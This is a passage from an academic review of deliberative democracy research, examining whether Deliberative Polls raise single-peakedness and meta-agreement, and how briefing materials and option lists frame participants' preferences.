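A better match between values and policies is an improvement only if people reached it in a sensible way. Suppose a man wants to protect the rainforest and also pave the road. He can become consistent by giving up the road, or by deciding that he never cared that much about the rainforest. On the reasons-as-rationalizations view, people choose first and adjust their reasons afterwards, so we would expect the second. The pairwise index and the EuroPolis slopes could each improve by the same amount in either case.

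The values in these studies can change within a few months, although they are supposed to be lasting predispositions. EuroPolis participants' average sense of being European, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 4.67 in the first survey to 5.20 on arrival, before the discussions had begun, and was 5.25 after the elections. The controls' average rose only from 4.27 to 4.34. Perhaps the invitation to an international event made participants feel more European.

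A third possibility is that participants learn which reasons are supposed to go with which policy. A speaker may explain that people who care about coral reefs want the track closed and people who care about tourism want it paved. Participants can then sort the statements and rank the policies to match, without working out whether closing the track would help the reefs. Their shared view of what the dispute is about would be a kind of meta-agreement, but they would have taken it from the speaker.

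Niemeyer and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, because a single framework would have to be very comprehensive and persuasive to win over a whole group that hears advocates from different sides. They also found no sign that the experts' framing was driving their results. They add that there is nothing wrong with adopting an expert's framework after reflecting on it. That is true, but the index doesn't distinguish people who adopted a framework after reflection from those who adopted it without reflecting.

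Researchers could separate some of these explanations by comparing the considerations people reported before the event with their policy rankings from after it, and then the considerations from after with the rankings from before. Each comparison keeps one set of answers as it was before the event and lets only the other change.

| What happened | Old considerations with new policies | New considerations with old policies |
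|---|---|---|
| People changed policies to fit their values | Match improves | Little change |
| People restated their values to fit their policies | Little change | Match improves |
| People adopted a new set of values and policies together | Little change | Little change |

A control group would show how much the match between people's values and policy choices changes from one survey to the next without deliberation. Kreia Umbelino and Veri already provide data for a first attempt, with individual answers from before and after deliberation in 24 cases. Their package also calculates how reliably people answered the statements and the policy questions, which would help show whether people had only become more careful.

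This comparison can't distinguish someone who worked out which policy fits her values from someone who kept her old values and picked the policy a speaker told her to associate with them. To tell the two apart, researchers could describe a new option that nobody had discussed, such as a ferry that would replace part of the track, and ask participants to rank it. A person who understands how the road affects the reefs should be able to rank the ferry in line with her values. The ranking should fit less well for someone who has only learned which policies go with which values, because she hasn't been told where the ferry belongs.

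Electoral reform offers another test, because an outsider can work out which system serves which goal. Someone who wants each party's share of seats to match its share of votes has good reason to prefer a proportional system, whatever the rest of the group thinks. The citizens' assembly in British Columbia faced such a choice in 2004, when it drew up a question for a referendum on electoral reform. But Niemeyer and colleagues note that towards the end its members felt pressure to join a consensus, so as to have more influence on the referendum. A member's final vote might then have reflected tactics as well as her goals. Her private rankings of the goals and the systems, recorded before that pressure began, would better show whether she preferred the system that served her goals.

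## Single-peakedness: whether rankings come to share one dimension

Suppose three people are choosing among options x, y and z. The first ranks them x-y-z, the second y-z-x and the third z-x-y. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. Whatever the group chooses, a majority would rather have something else. Political scientists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

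A cycle gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If the group votes on x and y first and then puts the winner up against z, z wins. If it starts with y and z, x wins, and if it starts with z and x, y wins. The political scientist William Riker argued that such paradoxes make majority votes meaningless.

If the third person swaps her second and third choices, she ranks the options z-y-x. Option y then beats each of the others by two votes to one, and the cycle disappears. The three people still have different favourites, but their rankings now fit a single line in the order x, y, z. Each person likes the options less the further they lie from her favourite in either direction, so the rankings are single-peaked. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that an odd number of people with single-peaked rankings can't produce a cycle, and that the favourite of the person in the middle of the line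 wins.

No individual became more coherent when the cycle disappeared. The third person's old ranking was as consistent as her new one. Any strict ranking (one without ties) is single-peaked along some line, so her old ranking conflicted only with other people's rankings.

Someone can have good reasons for a ranking that doesn't fit the shared dimension. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, give the example of coal, natural gas and wind. Coal is the cheapest and dirtiest, wind is the cleanest and most expensive, and gas is in between on both. Most people who think about cost and pollution will rank gas first or second. But someone might rank wind first, coal second and gas last because she thinks gas isn't clean enough to justify costing more than coal. If she reached that view by deliberating, her preferences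 may have improved while the group moved further from single-peakedness.

### Measuring how well a group fits one line

In a large group, people's rankings almost never all fit the same line. Researchers therefore measure proximity to single-peakedness as S = m/n, where n is the number of people in the group and m is the largest number whose rankings fit the same line.

With three options, a strict ranking fits a line unless the middle option comes last. The best line is therefore the one whose middle option the fewest people rank last, and S is the share of people who don't rank it last. In the cycle, each option comes last once, so S is 2/3. After the third person's change, nobody ranks y last, so S is 1.

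S can't fall to zero if everyone gives a strict ranking. With k options, its lower bound is

2^(k−1) / k!.

A ranking that fits a given line can be built from the bottom up. The least-liked option must be at one end of the line, the next at one end of what remains, and so on. With k options, this takes k − 1 choices between two ends, so 2^(k−1) of the k! possible rankings fit. By symmetry, each ranking fits the same fraction of all possible lines. Averaged over all lines, the share of any group that fits is therefore exactly this fraction, and the best line fits at least that share. This minimum is 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five, so an S of 0.70 is barely above the minimum with three options but far above it with five.

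A higher S makes cycles less likely, though only an S of 1 rules them out. Suppose 49 people rank three options x-y-z, 49 rank them y-z-x and two rank them z-x-y. S is 0.98, but x beats y by 51 to 49, y beats z by 98 to 2 and z beats x by 51 to 49. If the two people in the smallest group swapped x and y, y would beat both other options. In general, if a share e of the group puts the middle option last, a cycle can occur only if the winners of two of the three contests get less than ½ + e of the vote, so those contests must be closer as e shrinks. List and colleagues also generated a million random sets of rankings of three options for groups of various sizes. In groups of 101, the higher S was, the more often one option beat both others.

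### Thirteen issues in nine Deliberative Polls

List and colleagues calculated S before and after nine Deliberative Polls, which together covered thirteen issues. Participants ranked three to five options on each issue. Six Texas electricity companies each commissioned a poll on how to meet demand for power, and three of these polls also asked people to rank broader goals, such as low cost and a clean environment. The other polls dealt with Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, and two local issues in New Haven, Connecticut: the airport and the sharing of property-tax revenue between towns.

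They expected deliberation to have less effect on salient issues, which had already received a lot of public attention, because everyday debate would already have aligned people's rankings along a shared dimension. They judged salience to be low for the Texas electricity policies and New Haven's revenue sharing, moderate for the Texas goals, and high for the airport, the monarchy and the Australian head of state. The fifth column of the table gives the rise as a share of the range between the lower bound and 1. The last two columns, which cover ten of the issues, divide participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end.

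| Salience | Issues | Options | Rise in S | Rise as a share of the range | Rise in S, more knowledgeable half | Rise in S, less knowledgeable half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 4 | 0.141 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.133 |
| Moderate | 3 | 4 or 5 | 0.116 | 0.149 | 0.130 | 0.103 |
| High | 3 | 3 | −0.006 | −0.014 | 0.081 | −0.106 |
| All | 13 | 3 to 5 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.147 | 0.052 |

The results match the prediction about salience, but the three high-salience issues were also the only ones with three options. People can more easily make sense of three options without help, so deliberation may have had less to add for that reason. The adjustment for the lower bound doesn't settle this, because it corrects the scale of S but doesn't account for the difficulty of the task.

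On all ten issues, S rose more among the more knowledgeable participants. List and colleagues take this as a sign that people came to understand the issues in a similar way, rather than just copying the rankings of politicians they liked. But knowledge was not randomly assigned, and those who did well on the quiz may also have been better at ranking four or five options carefully, which would raise S whatever they had learned about the issue.

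Among less knowledgeable participants, S fell on the three high-salience issues. In Australia, it fell from 0.860 to 0.682. List and colleagues attribute such falls partly to a change in which line fits the most people. Some people's rankings came to fit a new line while others' still fitted the old one, so neither line fitted as many people as the old one had before. S can therefore fall when only some members of a group have reconsidered an issue.

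Greater agreement on first choices does not explain the rise in S. List and colleagues measured agreement by squaring the share of participants who put each option first and adding up the squares. This measure is 1 if everyone has the same first choice and 1/k if first choices split evenly among k options. It fell on nine of the thirteen issues, and by an average of 0.046 across all thirteen. Most of that fall came from three Texas polls, and agreement hardly changed on average on the other ten issues.

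The statistical evidence for each rise is approximate. List and colleagues estimate standard errors of about 0.03 to 0.06 for the changes, which would make nine of the thirteen significant. The estimates are calculated as if the best line were known in advance, but the researchers chose it from the same data. Four options can be arranged along twelve lines, so if 230 people answered at random, the best line would fit roughly 38 per cent of them, compared with a lower bound of 33 per cent. Choosing the line this way inflates S most when rankings have little structure, as they probably did before deliberation, so it would tend to hide part of a rise. On the other hand, the thirteen issues come from only nine groups of people, so they are not thirteen independent tests.

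Most of the polls also had no control group. The Australian poll had two substitutes: 227 people from the original sample who had not taken part, and a fresh sample of 3,439. In both groups, the majority still preferred a directly elected president and the best line stayed the same. Among participants, the best line changed and the majority came to favour a president appointed by parliament. The event therefore probably caused both changes. But S fell among participants, from 0.828 to 0.776, so the Australian poll can't show that deliberation raises it.

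### People who had no first choice

The largest group of results has a different problem. In three of the Texas polls, about a third of participants gave no single first choice of electricity policy before the event, perhaps because they tied several options or left the question blank. Afterwards nearly everyone gave one. List and colleagues define a single-peaked ranking as one with a most preferred option, so someone without a first choice can't fit any line but still counts in the size of the group. S would then rise when such people started to give a first choice, even if everyone else's rankings fitted together no better than before.

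The table shows S for the low-salience issues, recalculated using only the people who gave a first choice. The first six rows are the Texas polls on electricity policy, labeled by company.

| Poll | Gave a first choice, before and after | S, all participants | S, those with a first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWEPCO | 149 and 224, of 232 | 0.41 to 0.56 | 0.63 to 0.58 |
| CPL | 146 and 206, of 216 | 0.39 to 0.52 | 0.58 to 0.54 |
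| WTU | 156 and 225, of 230 | 0.37 to 0.50 | 0.55 to 0.51 |
| Entergy | 159 and 173, of 175 | 0.64 to 0.69 | 0.70 to 0.70 |
| HL&P | 174 and 189, of 192 | 0.52 to 0.68 | 0.57 to 0.69 |
| SPS | 215 and 215, of 222 | 0.56 to 0.65 | 0.58 to 0.67 |
| Revenue sharing, New Haven | 120 and 130, of 132 | 0.52 to 0.80 | 0.57 to 0.82 |

In the first three polls, the rise turns into a small fall. Across all thirteen issues, the average rise drops from 0.10 to about 0.05. This may overcorrect, because some people could have tied two neighbouring options for first place and still counted as fitting a line. But at least some of those without a full ranking must have counted against S, because the British figure before the event was 0.651, below the minimum of 0.667 for strict rankings of three options.

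The people who started giving a first choice may have formed a view for the first time, like some of those who stopped answering "no opinion" in the Meta events. They may also have found it easier to rank the options on a questionnaire than in an interview. Either way, a new ranking does not show that people had come to see the issue along the same dimension.

Random answers can have a similar effect. Suppose everyone's considered ranking of four options fits one line, but half the group answers at random. A third of the random rankings will fit the line by chance, so S is 0.67. If the share answering at random falls to a quarter, S rises to 0.83, although nobody's considered view has changed. Some individuals would still have improved, because their answers now reflect what they think. A retest soon after the event, with a control group, would help to distinguish a fall in random answering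 from a change in how people see the issue.

### What the best line means

S measures how many rankings fit a line, but not whether the order of options along that line means anything. If deliberation had led people to see electricity policy as a trade-off between cost and the environment, the best-fitting line should run from the greenest option to the dirtiest, and groups that ranked the same options should have ended up with nearly the same line.

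Three of the Texas polls offered the same four policies, and after deliberation each had a different best line:

- Entergy: fossil fuels, conservation, renewables, buying power from elsewhere
- HL&P: fossil fuels, renewables, conservation, buying power from elsewhere
- SPS: renewables, conservation, fossil fuels, buying power from elsewhere

Only the last line looks much like a scale from green to dirty. Buying power from elsewhere is at one end of all three lines, but that may just reflect its unpopularity. Only four to fourteen people in each poll ranked it first, and an option that most people rank last has to go at the end of the best line, whatever dimension they have in mind. Some of the differences between the lines could be due to chance, if a second line fitted nearly as many people as the best one. But the three polls provide little evidence that deliberation led people to a common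 view of what the choice was about.

With three options, the line that fits the most rankings is the one with the option that the fewest people ranked last in the middle. In Australia, that option was the directly elected president before the event and the president appointed by parliament afterwards. Participants may have come to see the appointed president as a compromise between the Queen and a directly elected president. But the line would have changed in the same way if they had simply come to like the appointed president more, and the number who ranked that option first did rise from 69 to 209.

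Revenue sharing in New Haven is a much clearer case. The four options were full local control over tax revenue, voluntary agreements between towns, state incentives to share and a state requirement to share. This order, from no sharing to compulsory sharing, best fit participants' rankings both before and after the event. List and colleagues had expected the largest gains where the options had a natural order, and this issue showed the largest gain of the thirteen. Most participants could have worked out the order by reading the options carefully.

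### Changing the order of the topics

New Haven also provides the strongest evidence that deliberation caused a rise in S. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes an experiment built into the event, which took place over a weekend in March 2002. In sixteen small groups, 132 residents of New Haven and the surrounding towns took part. Eight groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. Each half-day session included a small-group discussion and questions to a panel of experts. On Sunday everyone discussed both issues.

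Participants answered the same questions by telephone before the event, on paper after the first session, and on paper again at the end. By the second survey, both halves of the sample had accepted the invitation, received the same booklet, talked to their families, answered the questions once and spent a morning deliberating. They differed only in which issue they had discussed. If S rose more for those who had discussed revenue sharing, the cause was probably that session and not any of the experiences both halves shared.

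| Issue and group | Before | After the first session | End of the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing, discussed first (68 people) | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Revenue sharing, discussed second (64 people) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Airport, discussed first (64 people) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Airport, discussed second (68 people) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

On revenue sharing, S rose by 0.31 among those who discussed it in the first session and by only 0.07 among the others. When the others discussed it later, their S rose by 0.21, while the first group's hardly changed. Over the whole event, S for the full sample rose from 0.515 to 0.803.

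The comparison after the first session is uncertain, because the two groups differed by 0.15 with a standard error of about 0.08. Before the event, they had differed by 0.09 in the opposite direction, which makes the gap between their gains look larger. The standard errors also treat participants as independent, although people in the same small group heard the same arguments. But S rose sharply in each half of the sample during the period that included that half's session on revenue sharing, and chance is unlikely to have produced that pattern twice.

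The design rules out two explanations that most Deliberative Polls cannot. Panel conditioning can't explain the difference between the halves, because both had answered the same surveys the same number of times. The change from a telephone interview to a written questionnaire can't explain it either, because everyone went through that change.

The experiment can't separate the effect of discussion from that of the experts' answers, since each session contained both. Participants who discussed revenue sharing first got 24 per cent of the questions on it right before the event and 64 per cent after the first session, compared with 27 and 34 per cent for the other half. The facts they learned may have been enough to produce the effect. The experiment also can't show how long the effect lasts. Among those who discussed revenue sharing on Saturday morning, it was still present on Sunday, but nobody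 asked them again after they had gone home.

On the airport issue, S rose only from 0.773 to 0.811 for the whole sample, and the first session made almost no difference among people who discussed the airport then. Farrar and colleagues attribute this to salience. In the year before the event, the main local newspaper had published 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. By the first survey, people had probably noticed that ending, keeping and expanding the passenger service form a natural order. The number of options could also explain the difference between the two issues, because three options are easier to put in order than four.

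The New Haven results therefore show that a few hours of discussion and expert advice can lead people to rank options along a shared dimension when the subject is obscure and the options have an obvious order. They are weaker evidence about choices like the Texas one, where the options differ in several ways.

### A simulation of people who compromise

Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, used a computer simulation to study how deliberation affects a group's rankings. Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, describe the model in more detail and extend it. It works like this:

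1. Between 3 and 99 simulated people each start with a random ranking of three options. They may tie options, which makes 13 rankings possible.
2. One person announces her ranking, and everyone else moves towards it.
3. The next person announces her ranking, which may have changed since the start. A round ends when everyone has spoken once, and after a few rounds the rankings stop changing.

A listener gives the speaker a weight w between 0 and 1 and gives herself 1 − w. She then adopts the ranking r′ that minimises

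√( w × d(speaker's ranking, r′)² + (1 − w) × d(her own ranking, r′)² ),

where d is the distance between two rankings. Under one of the three distances that the researchers tried, turning a preference into a tie counts as one step and reversing it counts as two.

Suppose the listener ranks the options x-y-z, the speaker announces y-x-z and w is one half. The two rankings are two steps apart, so the formula gives 1.41 whether the listener keeps her own or adopts the speaker's. If she ties x and y and keeps z last, she is one step from each ranking and the formula gives 1. She chooses the tie because it has the lowest value. She would keep her own ranking only if she gave the speaker a weight below 0.25, and would adopt the speaker's only if that weight were above 0.75.

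Compromise in this model therefore produces ties. If a person ties x and y for first place, her ranking has a flat top rather than a peak, and Rad and Roy call such rankings single-plateaued. Single-plateaued rankings also allow a group to avoid cycles, provided everyone's ranking fits the same line. In the simulations by Rad and colleagues, deliberation brought groups closer to being single-plateaued under all three distances. It brought them slightly closer to strict single-peakedness under one distance but took them further from it under the other two, where people ended up indifferent more often. A researcher who counted only strict rankings could conclude that discussion had made a group less coherent when its members had compromised.

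Rad and Roy also found that when participants in the model strongly favoured their own opinions, deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them. With a weight of 0.1, the listener in the example would ignore the speaker. But if she heard z-y-x, the opposite of her own ranking, she would move one step, to a tie. Such small, uneven shifts don't necessarily bring a group's rankings closer to sharing one dimension.

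The simulations by Rad and colleagues probably describe a different process from the one in real Deliberative Polls, where participants did not generally agree more on their first choices after deliberating. The simulated people give no reasons, and the model doesn't represent what the options have in common, so they can't discover a shared dimension. The group becomes more coherent because its members' rankings become more alike. Rad and colleagues report that the rankings usually settle within about three rounds, at or very close to consensus. In one set of simulations, proximity to strict single-peakedness after deliberation averaged 0.227 with a standard deviation of 0.418, as would be expected if almost every group ended at exactly 0 or 1. A group scores 1 if everyone adopts the same strict ranking and 0 if everyone adopts the same ranking with a tie.

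In the simulations by Rad and colleagues, groups also tended to settle near the first speaker's ranking. Speaking first brought the group's final ranking closer to the speaker's original one by 22 per cent of the maximum distance, while having the most influence over others brought it closer by only 2 per cent. The advantage of speaking first shrank to about 5 per cent under one distance measure when people gave nobody else more weight than themselves. Groups in which the first speaker had the most influence also tended to end up closer to single-plateaued, so a group can look coherent because everyone has moved towards one person's opinion.

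Speaking order is unlikely to explain the results from New Haven. The sixteen groups talked separately, and their first speakers would probably have influenced them in different directions. But all participants read the same booklet, and everyone in the same half of the sample heard the same experts on Saturday. If people are drawn to what they encounter first, the booklet could have had the same effect on the whole sample that the first speaker has on a simulated group.

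### Testing for a shared dimension

In a University of Amsterdam master's thesis, *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, Sahrani (2025) tries to fill the gap in Rad and Roy's model by having simulated voters exchange views about both the policies and where the candidates stand on them. After these exchanges, groups had fewer cycles and were closer to single-peakedness. Sahrani set the model's parameters using changes of opinion in America in One Room, but that event did not ask participants to rank all the options. The data can therefore be used to check whether the simulated voters change their opinions by realistic amounts, but not whether real participants' rankings came to fit a single dimension.

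Researchers could test this better by calculating S for the forums in Kreia Umbelino and Veri's data, where participants ranked a list of policies before and after deliberating. They would have to interpret S carefully in small groups, because five options can be arranged along a line in 60 different ways. If twelve jurors ranked five options at random, one of those arrangements would probably fit several of them, and S would be well above its minimum of 0.13.

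One way to avoid this problem is to choose the line before looking at the rankings, which the wording of the revenue-sharing options in New Haven would have allowed. Another is to find the best line for a random half of the participants and see how well it fits the other half.

Researchers could also ask each participant to place the options on a line and say what its two ends stand for. If deliberation gives people a shared dimension, their lines and their descriptions of the ends should become more alike. Researchers could also use the lines to test individual coherence, which S can't do, by checking whether each person's ranking falls away from her favourite along the line she drew. A participant who puts gas between coal and wind but ranks it last would fail that test, unless she could explain that she was also judging the options by something not captured by the line.

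## Framing: whether deliberation frees people from a frame or gives them one

When a group's rankings come to fit a single dimension, its members may have worked out together what the choice is about, or they may have read it in the briefing booklet. S would rise either way, and attitude constraint and the match between values and policies could rise too.

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes one aspect of it. A newspaper can present an extremist group's rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety, and its choice may affect whether readers think the rally should be allowed. This influence on opinion is called a framing effect. Psychologists also use the term when people respond differently to two wordings with the same meaning, such as "200 of the 600 patients will live" and "400 of the 600 patients will die".

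Deliberation could change how much people depend on frames in two ways:

- Frame comparison: people hear several ways of seeing the issue, compare them and rely less on any one. If researchers had randomly given half of the people one frame and half another, the difference between the two halves' preferences would shrink.
- Frame adoption: people take up the dimension that the briefing, the experts or the moderator offers. Their preferences come to fit together better, but a different briefing would have led them to different preferences, which might have fitted together just as well.

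Deliberation can free people from one frame and give them another at the same event. A participant may arrive seeing a tax as her party sees it, drop that frame during the discussions and leave with the organisers' frame.

*Deliberative Distortions* holds that deliberation should bring people closer to their "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones they would hold with unlimited information and thought. Someone with unlimited information would have read every reasonable briefing on the subject. A participant who spends a weekend with one booklet may move closer to that attitude, or may only adopt the booklet's frame. The paper's finding that opinions within groups became only slightly more alike doesn't settle which happened, because people who share a frame can still disagree. For example, two people may both think energy policy is about cost and pollution but disagree about which matters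 more.

### Three steps to a shared dimension

List and colleagues explain how deliberation could lead people to a shared dimension without making them agree on what to choose. They call this meta-agreement, and describe three steps, using their example of coal, natural gas and wind:

1. Participants settle on a common issue dimension. They notice that some energy sources are cheap but dirty and others clean but expensive, and start to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment.
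2. They learn enough about each option to put them in the same order along that dimension, with gas between coal and wind.
3. Each person picks a favourite and ranks the other options by how far they lie from it. Someone who cares most about the environment ranks them wind, gas, coal.

People may go through these steps without noticing. They could also do so alone, if each happened to arrive at a similar view of the issue.

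List and colleagues imagine participants building the dimension from the reasons they exchange. But a booklet that describes every energy source by its price and emissions can take readers through the first two steps before anyone speaks. The third step is then fairly easy, and the resulting rankings would fit a line as well as if the participants had found the dimension themselves.

### Copying a ranking

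Rankings can also come to fit one line without anyone thinking about a dimension. In a 2004 criticism of the meta-agreement argument, Jonathan Aldred suggested that participants may take cues from political elites. If the politicians' rankings fit a line, their followers' rankings will fit it too. A woman who trusts an environmentalist may copy the ranking "wind, gas, coal" without knowing why gas comes second.

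Cue-taking and frame adoption both involve taking something from other people, but a person who adopts a frame can do more with it.

| How the rankings came to fit | What the person takes from others | Could she place a new option, such as nuclear power? | Would a briefing built on another dimension have changed her ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants compared several dimensions and settled on one | Reasons | Yes | Probably not much |
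| She adopted the dimension in the briefing | A dimension and the facts about each option | Yes, once she knew its cost and emissions | Probably |
| She copied a ranking | The ranking | No, until someone she trusted had ranked it | Only if it changed whom she trusted |

List and colleagues answer Aldred mainly by pointing out that S rose more among the more knowledgeable participants. They measured knowledge by final quiz scores instead of gains because people who already know most of the answers have little room to improve on a short quiz. They also point out that participants learned a lot. The average share of correct answers rose by 22 percentage points across the seven sets of quiz questions they used, which had five to twelve questions each.

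This is some evidence against cue-taking, since a person who only wants to copy a ranking has no need to learn how property tax works. The evidence is weaker because people who follow politics closely tend to know more facts and also know better which positions go with which side. List and colleagues can also argue that S rose most on obscure subjects, where politicians had said little in public and there were few rankings to copy. However, the officials and experts on the panels could have supplied some.

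Neither argument counts against frame adoption. Someone who reads the booklet carefully will do well on the quiz and learn the booklet's dimension, so frame adoption also predicts a larger rise in S among knowledgeable participants. It predicts a larger rise on obscure issues too, because people who have heard nothing about a subject have no competing frame. List and colleagues' results therefore make it less likely that participants just copied each other's or politicians' rankings, but don't show where the shared dimension came from.

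### What meta-agreement requires

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, accept that the three steps would make rankings single-peaked, but object that each step requires much more agreement than it seems to.

They start from two of Aldred's counterexamples. People may agree that hair colour is what matters, but colours have no natural order, so they still can't arrange the options along a line. Or they may agree on hair length, which does have an order, but someone may like very short and very long hair and dislike anything in between. Agreeing on a dimension is therefore not enough without the second and third steps.

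The first step is a normative agreement, because it concerns what should count in the decision. Ottonelli and Porello point out that people rarely defend an option by calling it the least productive, and instead appeal to another value, such as fairness. If everyone agreed on the facts and accepted that only productivity mattered, they would all rank the options the same way. To disagree along a single dimension, people have to accept two values and agree that these are opposed.

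Cost and the environment are opposed in the case of coal, gas and wind. The opposition has to hold for every pair of options, so that

x is cheaper than y if and only if y is cleaner than x.

Adding one option can break this rule. Insulating homes may be both cheaper and cleaner than building a gas plant, so it doesn't fit on a line from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive. Conservation was an option in all six Texas polls, which may be one reason the three groups that ranked the same electricity policies ended up with three different lines.

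The second step requires people to agree on the facts and on what words mean. Ottonelli and Porello think political disagreements are often about these things, because people share a goal but dispute which policy will achieve it. In their example, two feminists who both want the most equal policy may rank the options in opposite orders because they disagree about what "equality" means. One may see mandatory maternity leave as egalitarian, while the other sees it as deeply inegalitarian.

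A good briefing can settle some of the facts, such as the price of gas, but it can't settle what equality means without taking sides. If participants leave with the same definition of a disputed word, the organisers may have influenced them more than if they had only learned the price of gas.

The third step is supposed to follow from rationality. Someone who accepts the dimension and the order of the options but ranks the option furthest from her favourite second appears to be making a mistake. Ottonelli and Porello suggest that the person who dislikes medium-length hair is really judging by something else, perhaps how young or "cool" a haircut looks. A resident of New Haven could similarly want either a busy airport or none, because a small one would bring noise without useful flights. Her ranking makes sense, and she agrees with everyone else about the order of the options, yet she still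 ranks the option furthest from her favourite second.

We can always explain a ranking that breaks the pattern by saying that the person has another dimension in mind, but if we explain every such ranking this way, no ranking could show that the third step had failed. Ottonelli and Porello also note that until people rank the options, an observer knows only that they are using the same words. Someone whose ranking doesn't fit may never have accepted the shared dimension, and calling her irrational would penalise her for seeing the issue differently.

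They conclude that meta-agreement can be harder to reach than agreement on a policy. In many countries, feminists and liberals with different ideas of equality have supported gender quotas. These groups reached the same ranking without sharing a view of what the issue was about. Rankings can also come to fit one line this way, so a rise in S does not prove meta-agreement.

These objections are more serious for meta-agreement as an ideal than as an explanation of the polls. S can rise even if only some participants go through the three steps, and nobody claims that a whole group did. But Ottonelli and Porello also object that meta-agreement leaves people free to rank the options differently while requiring them all to describe the choice in the same way. Supporters of meta-agreement reply that the shared dimension stays open to challenge. Ottonelli and Porello answer that pluralism means having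 different ways of seeing an issue at the same time, not just being able to replace one shared view with another. On their account, some of the people who raise a group's S may have given up a distinctive view of the problem.

### Conversations between people given different frames

The political scientist James Druckman and his co-author ran two experiments that come closer to testing frame comparison, because they decided which frame each person saw.

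In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), Druckman and Nelson randomly assigned people to read one of two articles on campaign finance reform. One presented the reform as a threat to free speech, and the other as a way to limit the influence of special interests. Some people then gave their opinions without discussing the issue. Others first discussed it in a small group whose members had either all read the same article or read different ones.

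Among people who didn't discuss the issue, those who had read about special interests supported reform more than those who had read about free speech. This framing effect persisted when people talked only with others who had read the same article, but disappeared in groups that included readers of both. When Druckman and Nelson contacted people again about ten days later, the effect had faded in any case.

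Druckman's second experiment in *Political Preference Formation* (2004) used pairs of wordings with the same meaning, including a choice between medical programmes described by how many people would live or how many would die. Some people answered alone after reading one wording, and others after reading both. Others talked in groups where everyone had read the same wording, or in mixed groups where people had read different ones. Reading both wordings or talking in a mixed group greatly reduced the framing effect and often removed it. Talking with people who had read the same wording reduced it less.

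In both experiments, people relied less on a frame when they met someone with a different one. Discussion without such a person reduced this reliance much less. This supports the frame-comparison hypothesis for discussions that include people with different frames.

A Deliberative Poll only partly meets that condition. Random selection and random seating bring together people who have picked up different frames from their newspapers, families and parties, much as in Druckman's mixed groups. But all the participants have read the same booklet, so with respect to the booklet's frame they resemble the groups in which everybody had read the same article, and those groups kept the frame they were given.

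A framing effect can also disappear without anyone's opinion becoming more coherent. Suppose readers of the free-speech article rate the reform 3 out of 7 on average and readers of the other article rate it 5. If everyone in the mixed groups settles on 4, the effect is gone. Some may have weighed free speech against corruption, while others may only have compromised with their group. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking about related policies, such as limits on political advertising. A person who had weighed the two values should give an answer that fits her view of the reform.

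### How organisers set a frame

Organisers can frame an issue without arguing for either side, by choosing which options people can rank, which facts the booklet contains and which topics the questionnaire covers. Barisione (2012) raises this problem in *Framing a Deliberation*. Calvert and Warren (2014), in *Deliberative Democracy and Framing Effects*, also treat frames as a danger to deliberation, but argue that well-designed forums can weaken the influence of the frames people bring with them.

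The Texas electricity polls show how much a list of options can matter. Three of the companies asked participants to rank broad goals, and each used a different list.

| Company | Goals on every list | Other goals on this list | Majority's preferred goal before | Majority's preferred goal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEPCO | Low cost, environmental quality | Not depending on one resource, using renewables, flexible production | Using renewables | Not depending on one resource |
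| CPL | Low cost, environmental quality | Creating jobs, using renewables | Using renewables | Environmental quality |
| WTU | Low cost, environmental quality | Adequate supply now and in future, meeting everyone's basic needs, few outages | Meeting everyone's basic needs | Adequate supply now and in future |

In two of the three polls, the goal that won after deliberation was missing from the other two companies' lists. At SWEPCO's event, the number of participants who ranked avoiding dependence on one resource first rose from 34 to 104, out of 232. CPL's customers might have liked that goal as much, but they couldn't choose it. The companies served different areas, so the comparison doesn't prove that the lists caused the different results. But it shows that a group can reach a clear and apparently considered ranking of goals that depends on which goals the organisers included.

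Organisers also decide how finely to divide the options. WTU listed coal and natural gas separately, while the other five companies offered a single fossil-fuel option. Someone who saw gas as a compromise between cheap coal and clean wind could express that view in WTU's poll but not in the others.

A list of options can also leave out the status quo. In the British poll on the monarchy, participants ranked three options, all of them changes: a monarchy with a more ordinary royal family, and two kinds of republic. Participants who supported the monarchy as it was had to rank reforms they didn't want. The more ordinary royal family was the most popular option, but it may have attracted both people who wanted it and people who only wanted to avoid a republic.

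Even the wording of a fair list of options can suggest a dimension. New Haven's options for revenue sharing encouraged people to think about compulsion. List and colleagues accept that people could have ordered the options differently. If the organisers had described each option by how much money it would move from rich towns to poor ones, participants might have seen a choice about redistribution. S could have been just as high, with different people at each end of the dimension.

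The setting of an event may also act as a frame. In Sanders (2012), *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, participants in EuroPolis became more liberal on immigration and greener on climate change than the control group. They also became more favourable to the European Union, although it was not one of the two discussion topics. The European Community had paid for the event, and participants from all over the EU spent three days together in a hotel outside Brussels, talking through interpreters. This may well have made them think of immigration as a common European problem.

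Sanders tested five explanations for the changes of opinion: the kind of people who attended, what they learned, the quality of the discussions, pressure to conform in small groups, and the influence of others at the event, such as experts and politicians. He found none of them satisfactory. He measured the last one using participants' own ratings of how much each part of the event had helped clarify their thinking.

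This is weak evidence against framing by the organisers. People may not know what influenced them. More importantly, Sanders looked for reasons why some participants changed more than others, but they all had the same briefing and setting. If the booklet moved everyone by about the same amount, comparing participants would hardly reveal its influence.

The schedule at EuroPolis may have limited the experts' influence. The small groups met before the sessions with experts and politicians, so participants could first work out for themselves what they wanted to know. But they had already received the briefing materials.

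### Learning the other side's arguments

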